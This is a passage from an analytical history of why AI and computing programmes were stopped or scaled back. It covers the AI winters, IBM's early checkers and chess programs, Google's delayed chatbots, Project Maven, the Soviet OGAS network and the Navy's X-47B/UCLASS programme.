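DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, but a new office director withdrew support before they finished it. He reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against the agency.

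### Was there an AI winter?

Popular histories often describe two "AI winters", periods when funders lost faith and withdrew their money. They usually date the first from 1974 to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s.

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the first AI winter never happened, at least not across the whole field. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books also became more common in the 1970s.

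Neither figure measures research funding, and people can join a society while their grants shrink. But Haigh's explanation also fits the funding history. The cuts hit a few prominent places, such as Edinburgh and SRI, whose researchers later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many other universities. The 1970s therefore look more like a series of halts, each with its own cause, than a general retreat.

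National Research Council figures on US federal spending for AI research appear at first to contradict the story of the second AI winter.

| Year | Outside Strategic Computing ($ million) | Including Strategic Computing ($ million) | DARPA's basic AI research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 56.6 | 105.6 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 94.1 | 157.1 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 136 | 252 | 41 |
| 1987 | 165 | 257 | 44 |
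| 1988 | 159 | 274 | 36 |

Federal spending on AI outside Strategic Computing nearly tripled in four years. The government therefore did not abandon AI in the mid-1980s, and that programme's troubles are a poor guide to the whole field.

However, the table ends before most of Schwartz's deeper reductions, so it can't settle what happened next. In 1988, spending outside Strategic Computing fell by about 4%. DARPA cut its own basic AI research by 18%, but civilian agencies spent more on basic research that year, which offset much of DARPA's cut in the total.

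The column that includes Strategic Computing probably counts a good deal of hardware as AI. It adds $116 million for the programme in 1986, the same figure Roland and Shiman give for the programme's entire allocation at one point that year. The programme also paid for new computer designs and microchips.

Other evidence suggests that the second winter was real. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Grants became harder to get, and investors stopped backing AI start-ups. He found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. The decline is compatible with the federal boom in the table because it came afterwards. The field's rapid growth on public money also left it more exposed when that money went elsewhere.

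### When a company pays

Companies helped bring on the second winter for their own reasons. Many had invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into working configurations, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

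But the rules had to change whenever the products did. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies bought the software to save on experts, but then had to hire new ones to maintain it. DEC saved enough to justify this expense, but few other businesses could afford it for long. In terms of the decision rule, those businesses had considered the cost of building the system but overlooked how high c would stay afterwards.

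The firms that made specialised computers for AI collapsed because Sun Microsystems and others rapidly improved general-purpose workstations, and customers no longer needed the very expensive specialised machines. Their collapse did not depend on any decline in the AI software. Some expert systems survived under less fashionable names, and in the 1990s companies sold much the same idea as "business logic".

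Frontier companies face similar calculations in 2025 and 2026, but they do not have to publish the kind of budgets and targets that DARPA left on record. When a company drops a model, its research programme may continue almost uninterrupted, because the staff and computers can move to the next model.

If a company does not explain why it withdrew a model or product, cost or disappointing results are reasonable guesses. But it may also have dropped a model that worked well and covered its costs because it found a more profitable use for the same computers.

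## Frightened customers, shareholders and staff

An organisation can stop AI work because other people object to it, even if the work succeeds technically and costs little. Customers may refuse to buy, shareholders may complain and employees may resign. Histories of AI often cite IBM around 1960 as the first example, but much of that story comes from people's recollections years later. Google's decisions between 2016 and 2023 are better documented.

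### IBM's three programs

In the 1950s IBM employees wrote three of the best-known early AI programs. Arthur Samuel's program played checkers, Alex Bernstein's played chess and Herbert Gelernter's proved theorems in school geometry. Their main supporter inside the company was Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed one of IBM's first computers and helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop.

Samuel began working on checkers at the University of Illinois, where he and his colleagues had $110,000 to build a computer and soon realised it was not enough. He hoped that a program able to beat the world champion would bring publicity and more money. He moved to IBM in 1949. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled that IBM disliked an engineer "wasting company time playing checkers", so he did most of the work in his own time. He added a learning feature partly to make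 the project look respectable. The program could also run continuously, which made it useful for testing new machines. The test crews let him use up to four computers at once between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. in return for reports on how the machines behaved.

Gelernter's geometry program was an official project. It used an idea Marvin Minsky had proposed at Dartmouth: giving the program a diagram, as a teacher would give a student. Before trying to prove that two angles were equal, for example, the program could check them in the diagram and avoid a hopeless search if they differed. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that Rochester thought this was a good project for IBM. Rochester gave it to Gelernter, who had just finished his doctorate, and hired McCarthy as a consultant.

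Bernstein and three colleagues described their chess program in a 1958 paper. At each turn it chose seven plausible moves, then seven plausible replies to each, and continued until it had looked two moves ahead for both players. That came to 2,800 positions, which took an IBM 704 about eight minutes.

### The complaint and the campaign

The usual account of what happened next comes from Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979), based largely on interviews. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes the main passages. IBM had officially justified Bernstein's use of its first 704 by saying that chess would show business people that computers could solve problems as hard as theirs. But at a shareholders' meeting, investors demanded that IBM's president, T. J. Watson, explain why the company was wasting money on games.

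IBM's sales executives feared that customers would find computers so "psychologically threatening" that they would refuse to buy them. They therefore began a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron" that could do only what people told it to.

The shareholders thought the programs were frivolous and doubted that B, the benefit in the decision rule, would ever be worth the cost. The sales executives thought the programs were too impressive. They were concerned about L, because a frightened customer might cancel an order for a business computer that had nothing to do with chess. Both complaints gave Watson a reason to limit the work.

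Customers had some reason to be nervous. In 1958 Herbert Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell announced that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics listed more than 800 publications on automation and related changes between 1956 and 1963. President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the main domestic challenge of the 1960s. A manager deciding whether to order a computer might well have wondered whose job it would replace. This suggests that the sales executives' fear was reasonable, but it doesn't show that IBM lost any sales.

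### How strong is the evidence about IBM?

The best evidence that IBM turned against AI is the internal report of about 1960, but the company kept working on checkers and chess. The National Research Council does not give the report's reasons, and it acknowledges that its chapter on AI made little use of archival records.

NCCU's article goes further and claims that IBM suspended its AI projects and that Samuel left to join competitors in Europe. The second claim is almost certainly wrong. McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990), his colleagues at Stanford, write in their obituary *Arthur Samuel* that he stayed at IBM until 1966 and played a large part in setting up IBM's own European laboratories. They also write that after two editors asked him in 1961 for an example of his checkers program's best play, he arranged a game in which it beat the Connecticut state champion, so IBM evidently had not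 stopped him from working on it.

The claim about shareholders is harder to judge. McCarthy and Feigenbaum write that Watson predicted a demonstration of the checkers program would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, and that it did. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a later book, which says that the program was first shown to the public on television on 24 February 1956 and that Watson arranged for shareholders to see it. Neither account gives the share prices, and other news could have caused the rise. Still, if the story is even roughly true, investors had welcomed computer games only a few years before they supposedly complained about them.

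Both stories could be true. One demonstration is cheap advertising, but a shareholder might object when a company keeps several people working on games for years. That complaint doesn't fit Samuel's project well, because he mostly used his own evenings and machines that IBM had to test anyway. It is more reasonable for Bernstein's, since he had official access to an expensive new computer.

It is also unclear which Watson was involved. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) writes that she first heard the story from Samuel, who blamed T. J. Watson Sr. for worrying that talk of intelligent computers would scare customers away. Watson Sr. died in June 1956, so he cannot have made a decision in about 1960. His son, also called Thomas, was running the company by then. The father may have expressed the worry earlier, or people retelling the story may have confused the two men.

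The evidence therefore supports a more modest account, in which IBM declined to build a large AI programme but let some small projects continue. Fear of customers' reactions probably explains the advertising, but its influence on the research decision is uncertain, since nobody has produced a document connecting that fear to the decision.

IBM had other reasons to lose interest. None of the three programs was close to being a product. Rochester, the work's strongest advocate, spent 1958 and 1959 as a visiting professor at MIT. Samuel was a poor substitute because, according to McCarthy and Feigenbaum, he did not enjoy the office politics needed to win more support for his research.

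IBM's later behaviour also suggests that it treated AI differently in its advertising than in its research. At a party in 1983, Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, told McCorduck that the company had no bias against AI, and pointed to its work on robotics and speech recognition. He said that IBM had not seen much potential in programs that reasoned with symbols until a few years earlier, which is a technical reason rather than a commercial one. Yet about two years before the party, IBM had bought full-page advertisements to reassure the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. A legislative assistant in Washington told McCorduck that IBM would approve large government spending on new computers only if nobody called them AI machines.

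McCorduck had criticised IBM for its hostility to AI, but she later decided that Gomory was right and the company had taken the field seriously despite its advertising. If so, fear of frightening customers changed how IBM described its work more than it changed the work.

### Why an incumbent may hold back a new product

IBM's AI programs ran on IBM's computers, so a successful program might have helped the company sell more of them. An incumbent has a stronger reason to hold back when a new product would take customers from its old one. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

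Suppose an old product earns 60, and a replacement would earn 80 but cost 30 to launch. The incumbent would earn only 20 more, which does not cover the cost, so it declines. An entrant has no old product to lose, so it gains the full 80 and launches.

The incumbent's choice changes if a rival is about to enter. Suppose the rival's product would leave the incumbent with only 10 from its old business, but the incumbent could still earn 80 by launching first. Launching would then increase its earnings by 70.

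| Company | Earns if it launches | Earns if it does not | Increase | After launch cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, no rival | 80 | 60 | 20 | −10 |
| Entrant | 80 | 0 | 80 | +50 |
| Incumbent, rival about to enter | 80 | 10 | 70 | +40 |

The technology is equally good in all three rows. If the incumbent holds back for years and then launches in a hurry because the competition has changed, an outsider might wrongly think that its engineers have suddenly solved a problem.

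In practice an incumbent has to decide before it knows whether a rival will appear. If r is the chance that one does, holding back earns 60(1 − r) + 10r on average, or 60 − 50r. Launching earns 80 − 30 = 50, so the incumbent should launch once r is above 20%.

The incumbent can wait longer if it can catch up. Suppose that a late launch would still earn 60, or 30 after costs. The incumbent would then launch in response to a rival and end up with 30 instead of 10. Waiting now earns 60 − 30r on average, and an early launch makes sense only if r is above 33%. A company with a finished product in its laboratory, and enough money and customers to catch up, can rationally ignore a risk that would alarm a weaker firm.

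Richard Gilbert and David Newbery make the opposite case in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). They argue that a monopolist may have more reason than an entrant to secure a new technology, because competition would destroy profits the monopolist could otherwise keep. This is compatible with Arrow's argument, which applies when the monopolist feels safe, whereas theirs applies when it expects somebody else to get the technology if it does not. Even then, the monopolist may secure the technology and leave it unused.

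In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Mitsuru Igami studied why established makers of computer disk drives were slower than newcomers to adopt a smaller type of drive, although they could do so more cheaply and had good reason to get ahead of their rivals. He estimated that their reluctance to compete with their own products explained more than half of the gap.

### Google's chatbots

Google had capable chatbots well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues described one called Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Human judges checked whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena's best version scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best other chatbot tested. Google said in its announcement that it would not release a public demonstration for the time being, because of unsolved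 problems with safety and bias.

Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in The Wall Street Journal's *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023) that two of the people behind Meena, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to add it to the company's voice assistant and to offer a public demonstration. Executives refused, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

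Google presented Meena's successor, LaMDA, at a conference in May 2021. More than a year later, it began letting small groups of users try a few restricted demonstrations. Google withheld both systems from general release but did not conceal them, since it published papers on both and showed LaMDA on stage.

Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT became popular. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement for it contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value two days after the announcement. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March anyway. Davey Alba and Julia Love reported in Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses,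 Employees Say* (2023) that an employee who tested Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar".

This is the pattern in the table, where an incumbent waits while it feels safe and hurries once a rival enters. But the pattern does not show that Google was protecting its search business, because Google could have acted the same way out of fear for its reputation.

Organisations fear that a public failure will damage their reputation. Google had reason to worry, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users got it to produce racist messages. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up, according to CNBC. People relied on Google for correct answers, and a chatbot that invented facts could damage that trust. ChatGPT's success reduced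 this risk by showing that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. OpenAI had also already faced the first criticism.

Google had reason to fear that chatbots would reduce its search revenue. Search advertising earned its parent company, Alphabet, about $162 billion in 2022, 57% of Alphabet's revenue. A page of search results has room for several advertisements, while a chatbot gives one answer and may leave the user with no reason to click. Chatbots were also expensive to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the Financial Times the same month that any profit from search was extra income for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of it. He was promoting a competing product, but his description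 of the two companies' incentives was accurate.

Google refused requests to put a chatbot inside a voice assistant and to give a few outside researchers access. The voice assistant showed few advertisements, so the chatbot would have taken little money from search, and the researchers' access would have taken none. The threat to search revenue is therefore unlikely to have been the only reason for the refusals. Concern for reputation and doubt about whether the technology was ready explain them better. Fear for search revenue may explain why nobody senior pushed hard to solve the safety problems sooner. No public document shows how much weight executives gave to each motive.

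Google caught up, a possibility on which the second calculation relied. Its search revenue kept rising, to about $198 billion in 2024. But the delay also cost it money. The Wall Street Journal reported that in August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and De Freitas.

### Buying a rival's project to end it

An established company that worries about a new competitor can also buy it and stop its work. The clearest evidence comes from the drug industry, where researchers can use patents and trial registers to follow a project after its owner changes.

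Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied more than 16,000 drug projects in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). Acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were 23.4% less likely to show further development than acquired projects that did not. A project overlapped if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same type of disease in the same way. Overlap should have made little difference if buyers ended projects only because the science was disappointing.

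In a typical year after the purchase, 17.5% of the projects without overlap showed a new step in development, compared with 13.4% of those with overlap. The researchers used this gap to estimate how often companies buy a project in order to end it. If the projects bought for that purpose made no progress and the other overlapping projects continued at the normal 17.5%, then companies bought about 23% of the overlapping projects to end them (1 − 13.4/17.5). Only a minority of all purchases overlapped, so this came to 5.3% of the total. Other assumptions raised the figure to 7.4%.

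The drop in development was larger when the buyer faced few competitors and when its own patent had many years left. This fits Arrow's theory, because the buyer then had more profit to protect. Purchases thought to be of this kind were also unusually common just below the size at which companies had to notify the American competition authorities.

A buyer may have an innocent reason for ending an overlapping project, which is to use the scientists or the technology elsewhere. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma looked for evidence of this and found little. But their method identifies a pattern across many deals, so it cannot prove what any one buyer intended.

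The US Federal Trade Commission accused the drug company Questcor of buying the rights to a potential competitor to keep it off the market. Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other conditions, and had raised its price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a similar drug that other companies had hoped to develop as a cheaper alternative. In 2017 Questcor and its new owner, Mallinckrodt, agreed to pay $100 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

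The 5.3% to 7.4% estimate should not be applied to AI companies. A drug patent can stop anyone else from making the same molecule, so its owner can end the project for everyone, but AI researchers can resign and build something similar elsewhere, as De Freitas and Shazeer did. Large technology companies also often buy a small firm mainly to hire its staff, then close its product because they want those people to work on something else. From outside, this looks much like buying a firm to remove a competitor.

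### Boston Dynamics

Google bought Boston Dynamics, a maker of walking robots, in December 2013. Google had no robots of its own to protect, so the replacement effect does not explain why it wanted to sell the company just over two years later.

In February 2016 Boston Dynamics published a video of its humanoid robot Atlas walking through snow, lifting boxes and getting up after a man pushed it over. *Google Puts Boston Dynamics Up for Sale in Robotics Retreat* (Brad Stone and Jack Clark, Bloomberg, 2016) uses internal messages to describe the reaction inside Google. A Google communications director noted that some people online found the robot terrifying and thought it was ready to take people's jobs. She wanted to distance X, the company's research laboratory, from the video and said that X should not answer most of the questions it raised.

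The same report contains a stronger reason for Google to sell Boston Dynamics than the fear of its robots mentioned in those messages. Executives had decided that the company was unlikely to have a product to sell within the next few years. At a meeting in November 2015, three months before the video, a senior manager said that Google could not put 30% or more of its robotics resources into work that would take ten years. Boston Dynamics had also worked poorly with Google's other robotics groups.

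Public unease therefore probably affected Google's handling of publicity more than its decision to sell Boston Dynamics, much as at IBM. The research continued after the sale. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to buy the company in 2017, and the South Korean carmaker Hyundai took control in 2021.

### Project Maven

Google's employees had more influence over its work for the US Defense Department. In April 2017 the department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, because analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google provided software and expertise under a contract that most of its staff knew nothing about until early 2018. The news site Gizmodo reported it that March.

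Google's managers had worried about publicity from the start. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, advised colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the Pentagon contract. She warned that military AI was "red meat to the media". Scott Shane, Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi published her email in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (The New York Times, 2018).

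Employees wrote in a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people signed, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Six days later Google published AI principles, promising not to design AI for weapons but saying it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

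Greene's explanation is unusually direct evidence of a motive, because she gave it to employees rather than in a press release. It also fits the contract's small value. Google had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails published by The Intercept showed that managers hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year, but even that was less than 0.3% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. The company had far more to lose if it could no longer recruit and keep AI researchers, whom its competitors were eager to hire. Only a dozen of its more than 80,000 employees had resigned, but managers had to consider how many of the petition's signatories might follow.

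The employees ended Google's part in Maven, but the project continued because the Defense Department still wanted the software and could pay others to provide it. Business Insider reported in 2019 that Palantir, a data analysis company that already worked for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, had taken over much of the work. In May 2024 the department gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that had grown out of Maven, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest succeeded for employees who did not want to build military technology themselves, but those who hoped to keep AI out of drone warfare achieved much less, perhaps only some delay.

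Staff pressure also had less effect when more money was involved. Google and Amazon shared Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California in protest. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its AI principles.

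## Rivalry between agencies and services

A programme can lose its funding even when it works, stays within budget and alarms nobody, because it would move money, staff or authority from one government office to another. The office that expects to lose them has a reason to oppose the programme, and that reason gets stronger as the programme improves.

### Why success can strengthen the opposition

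Suppose a government spends 10 on a new system that would be worth 100 to it. If the system succeeds, the office that runs it gains 30 in budget and authority, and another office loses 20. Neither office pays for the work itself. (The numbers are invented.)

| Whose interests | Change if it succeeds | Score at a 20% chance of success | Score at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole government | +100 | +10 | +70 |
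| The office that runs it | +30 | +6 | +24 |
| The rival office | −20 | −4 | −16 |

A rival office may not bother to object to a programme with a 20% chance of success, but if a successful demonstration raises that chance to 80%, the office's expected loss is four times as large. The demonstration can therefore turn an indifferent office into an opponent, even though a programme manager might expect it to settle the argument.

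The government as a whole should still go ahead, but someone with power over both offices has to insist on it or compensate the office that loses. Agreement is much harder to reach if every affected office can block the plan. If five offices each have an 80% chance of agreeing, and decide independently, the chance that all five agree is only 33%, and with nine offices it falls to 13%.

Officials in these disputes often worry about losing control, which can mean losing control of a programme or of a machine. An office loses control of a programme when another office gets the right to run it, fund it or see its data. People lose control of a machine when it does things they did not intend and they cannot stop it. Officials who are worried about their office's control of the programme will usually accept the machine if their office gets to own it, but those who are worried about the machine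 will not, because it would be just as dangerous under a new owner.

### Kitov's network

Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet colonel, became head of the Defence Ministry's first computer centre in 1954. In January 1959 he wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposing to run the economy with computers and mathematical methods. The computers would gradually join a single national network. The leadership approved everything in the letter except the network, according to Kitov and Kitova, whose history of the Soviet network plans is sympathetic to the planners. Kitov is Anatoly Kitov's son, and Kitova is the daughter of Viktor Glushkov, who took up the idea after Anatoly Kitov.

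That autumn Kitov sent Khrushchev a second plan, known as the Red Book, for a network that the armed forces and the economy would share. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the reasoning was that the military needed underground computer centres for wartime, but these would have little to do in peacetime, so they could process economic data until a war began. Kitov also criticised the Defence Ministry's leaders for introducing computers too slowly.

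The leadership rejected the plan. The Communist Party expelled Kitov, he lost his senior post at the computer centre, and the army soon dismissed him too. A former colleague dates his expulsion to about June 1960 in the Virtual Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*.

The military's stated reason was that it did not want to combine military and civilian functions in its facilities. The objection was reasonable, because civilian users would have brought more people into contact with secret sites, and in a war the economy would have lost its computers just when planners had to reorganise production.

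But Kitov had already proposed a national network in January and kept his job, so technical doubt does not explain his later punishment. By the autumn he had also laid claim to the military's computers and told Khrushchev that its leaders were failing. His expulsion is therefore better evidence of the danger of going over superiors' heads than of hostility to computer networks.

The defence industry had no objection to Kitov's technology itself. In the 1960s he was chief designer of a management system for the Ministry of Radio Industry, and it became the model for nine defence ministries. A ministry could run such a system without sharing its computers or data.

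### Glushkov's plan for the economy

In 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy head of the Soviet government, told Glushkov to design a national system for managing the economy. Glushkov directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, one of the largest computing institutes in the world. The project became known by its Russian initials, OGAS.

Glushkov studied more than a thousand factories, mines, railways, airports and government offices. He then proposed about 100 large computer centres in industrial cities, joined by fast links and connected to 20,000 smaller centres in enterprises and other organisations. The network would collect reports from across the economy, store them in a shared data bank and use mathematical models to compare possible plans.

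OGAS was automated planning, not AI in today's sense. It would have calculated plans from models that economists and mathematicians had written. Glushkov's institute also did AI research, including work on programs to read ordinary text and prove theorems, but OGAS did not depend on that research. The case belongs here because a government considered handing much of its decision-making to computers and needed the agreement of the offices that made those decisions.

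In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was then fashionable in Moscow. Schlesinger seems to have mistaken the scientists' enthusiasm and the party's approving resolutions for agreement among the Soviet ministries.

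The government received Glushkov's draft in 1964. The head of the Central Statistical Administration, V. N. Starovsky, objected that it was too complex and expensive. Kitov and Kitova call his objections demagogic, but they had some basis. The plan included 20,000 local centres, and a census in January 1970 counted only about 5,500 working computers in the country, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Some of the local centres could have managed without a full computer, but the Soviet Union would still have had to build many machines.

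Starovsky also had an interest in the outcome. His administration collected the figures planners used. According to a declassified CIA paper on Soviet management systems, most enterprises without their own system got limited computing services from the administration's regional offices, which ran tabulating and sorting machines. Computer centres in the enterprises would have made many of those offices less necessary.

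Starovsky's administration and the state planning committee then got the job of reworking the plan. This was a good way to delay OGAS. It also gave the administration a chance to control the project, which created a new opponent.

### The Politburo's decision

The Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970. Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over 15 years and promised returns five times as large. Nobody could check that promise in advance, and Glushkov had an incentive to be optimistic.

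Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, led the opposition. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay by the historian Benjamin Peters, recounts that Garbuzov suggested starting with something simpler. He had recently seen a poultry farm in Minsk that used computers to control lights and music so that the hens would lay more eggs.

This may have been mockery, but a finance minister is supposed to question a 20-billion-rouble request, and starting with small systems that have already proved useful is a reasonable way to introduce a new technology.

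Peters does not believe this was Garbuzov's real motive. He thinks the minister wanted the money for his own ministry and wanted to keep OGAS away from the rival statistical administration. According to a rumour that Peters repeats, Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that if the statistical administration kept control of the project, the Finance Ministry would sabotage any reform it brought forward. If the rumour is true, Peters is probably right, because Garbuzov's objection depended on who would own OGAS. But it is only a rumour, and much of what historians know about the discussion comes from recollections Glushkov dictated shortly before his death in 1982.

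Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Kosygin, who now headed the government, were the two people best placed to overrule Garbuzov. Neither attended the meeting, according to Yee's (2017) review of Peters's book on the subject. The Politburo neither approved OGAS nor fully rejected it. A party congress the next year endorsed more local management systems but not the national network that would have joined them. Glushkov later proposed another network, which also got too little money.

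OGAS therefore had no clear cancellation date. Glushkov kept trying, and from 1968 to 1980 he sent the leadership nearly 80 notes, about one every two months.

### Gerovitch and Peters

In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) examines how government offices, economists and computer specialists each reshaped proposals for a nationwide Soviet computer network, which was never built. He argues that these seemingly technical plans were also about who would have information and power. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames the failure on "unregulated competition among self-interested institutions, bureaucrats, and others".

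Gerovitch and Peters agree that the ministries fought to protect themselves, but their findings are not fully independent. Peters writes that he based his book on a draft of Gerovitch's article.

Peters thinks OGAS failed because nobody made the ministries cooperate. He compares it with ARPANET, the American computer network that began operating in 1969 and later grew into the internet. In his view, ARPANET succeeded because of well-managed state subsidies and collaboration between researchers, while Soviet officials competed like capitalists. Several of the American researchers disliked the idea of sharing their computers, but ARPA (now DARPA) was paying for those computers and could insist. Only the top leadership in Moscow had that kind of power over both Garbuzov and Starovsky.

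Gerovitch puts more weight on the hierarchy itself. In the 1970s the Soviet government spent heavily on computers for management without changing who managed what. He writes in Nautilus that the ministries were like fiefdoms, and each built a system incompatible with the others. The computers also increased the number of documents circulating through the economy, from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. Many of the figures were wrong, because junior officials wanted to please their superiors.

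The difference matters for judging the 1970 decision. If Peters is right, a determined leader might have saved OGAS, and the Soviet Union lost something valuable. If Gerovitch is right, the network might have worked technically and still failed, because officials would have given it the same false figures. In that case, p in the decision rule was low for reasons unrelated to computers, and the Politburo may have been right to refuse the money, even if Garbuzov's reasons were selfish.

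The CIA paper partly supports Gerovitch. Its analysts expected managers to resist integrated systems because tight integration left "little room for error or obfuscation". Senior managers might fear losing control to their subordinates, who feared more control from above. Such managers would have had the motive and the opportunity to mislead a national network. But the flood of documents came from separate systems, so it can't show how a single network would have performed.

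The historians have a stronger case for rejecting the simplest explanation, that Soviet engineers could not build networks. Peters (2016) points out in a conference paper, *The Soviet Internet*, that the Soviet military had working networks. A civilian network of 20,000 centres would have been a much larger job, so cost and the shortage of computers remain serious objections to OGAS as Glushkov designed it, but weaker objections to a smaller network that could have grown over time.

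### The X-47B

The US Navy had a comparable dispute over an aircraft that had already passed its main tests. In the early 2000s DARPA, the Air Force and the Navy were developing unmanned combat aircraft together, but a Pentagon review broke up the programme in 2006. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, and the Navy continued alone with an aircraft for its carriers.

Northrop Grumman built two X-47B demonstrator jets for the Navy. An operator on the ship could give the jet instructions, such as to begin its approach, but the jet flew itself, using satellite navigation and rules that engineers had written in advance.

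On 10 July 2013 an X-47B landed twice on the carrier USS *George H.W. Bush*, off the coast of Virginia. On a third approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield on land, as its engineers had designed it to do. On 22 April 2015 it refuelled from a tanker in flight, another first for an autonomous aircraft.

The Navy soon stopped flying both aircraft. It had bought the X-47B to find out whether an unmanned jet could operate from a carrier, and never meant it to enter service. Some accounts treat the end of flying as the cancellation of a working weapon, although the X-47B had never fired or dropped one. The argument was about its successor, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) programme.

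### To strike, watch or refuel

In August 2013 USNI News, a naval news service, reported that a committee of senior officers from all the armed services had changed the requirements for UCLASS the previous December. The committee wanted a cheaper aircraft, mainly for watching terrorists in places with weak air defences. The aircraft would stay in the air for a long time but carry few weapons.

Randy Forbes, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, and Senator John McCain wanted an aircraft that could attack well-defended targets far from its carrier. Their main argument was that China had a missile that could threaten a carrier from roughly 800 nautical miles away, while the Navy's fighters could strike targets only about 500 miles out without refuelling. A carrier would therefore have to come within range of the missiles before its fighters could reach their targets.

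Satisfying both groups with one aircraft was hard. Circling for 14 hours requires efficient wings and a lot of fuel, while getting past modern radar requires carrying weapons inside a body shaped to reflect little of the signal. An aircraft that did both would have been larger and more expensive than the committee wanted.

In February 2016 the Pentagon told the Navy to turn UCLASS into an unmanned tanker that would refuel other aircraft. At the same time it planned to buy more F/A-18 Super Hornets and speed up work on the F-35, both piloted fighters. In 2018 Boeing won an $805 million contract for the first four tankers, called the MQ-25.

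### Did pilots kill the strike aircraft?

Critics often blame the Navy's pilots for its reluctance to build an unmanned strike aircraft. Pilots run naval aviation, and an officer's career there depends on flying and on commanding people who fly. An unmanned strike aircraft would threaten their most prestigious job, whereas an unmanned tanker would relieve them of refuelling other aircraft, which used up 20% to 30% of the Super Hornets' flights. The Pentagon's 2016 plan fits this explanation well, as it put more money into piloted fighters and gave the unmanned aircraft a supporting role.

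An honest explanation fits the plan just as well. A tanker addressed the range problem that Forbes and McCain had raised, with less technical risk. The commander of the Navy's air forces later estimated that the MQ-25 would let the fighters operate 300 to 400 miles farther out. A tanker can also stay away from the most dangerous airspace, so it needs less stealth and no weapons. It would give the Navy daily experience of using unmanned aircraft from carriers, which two demonstrators could not provide.

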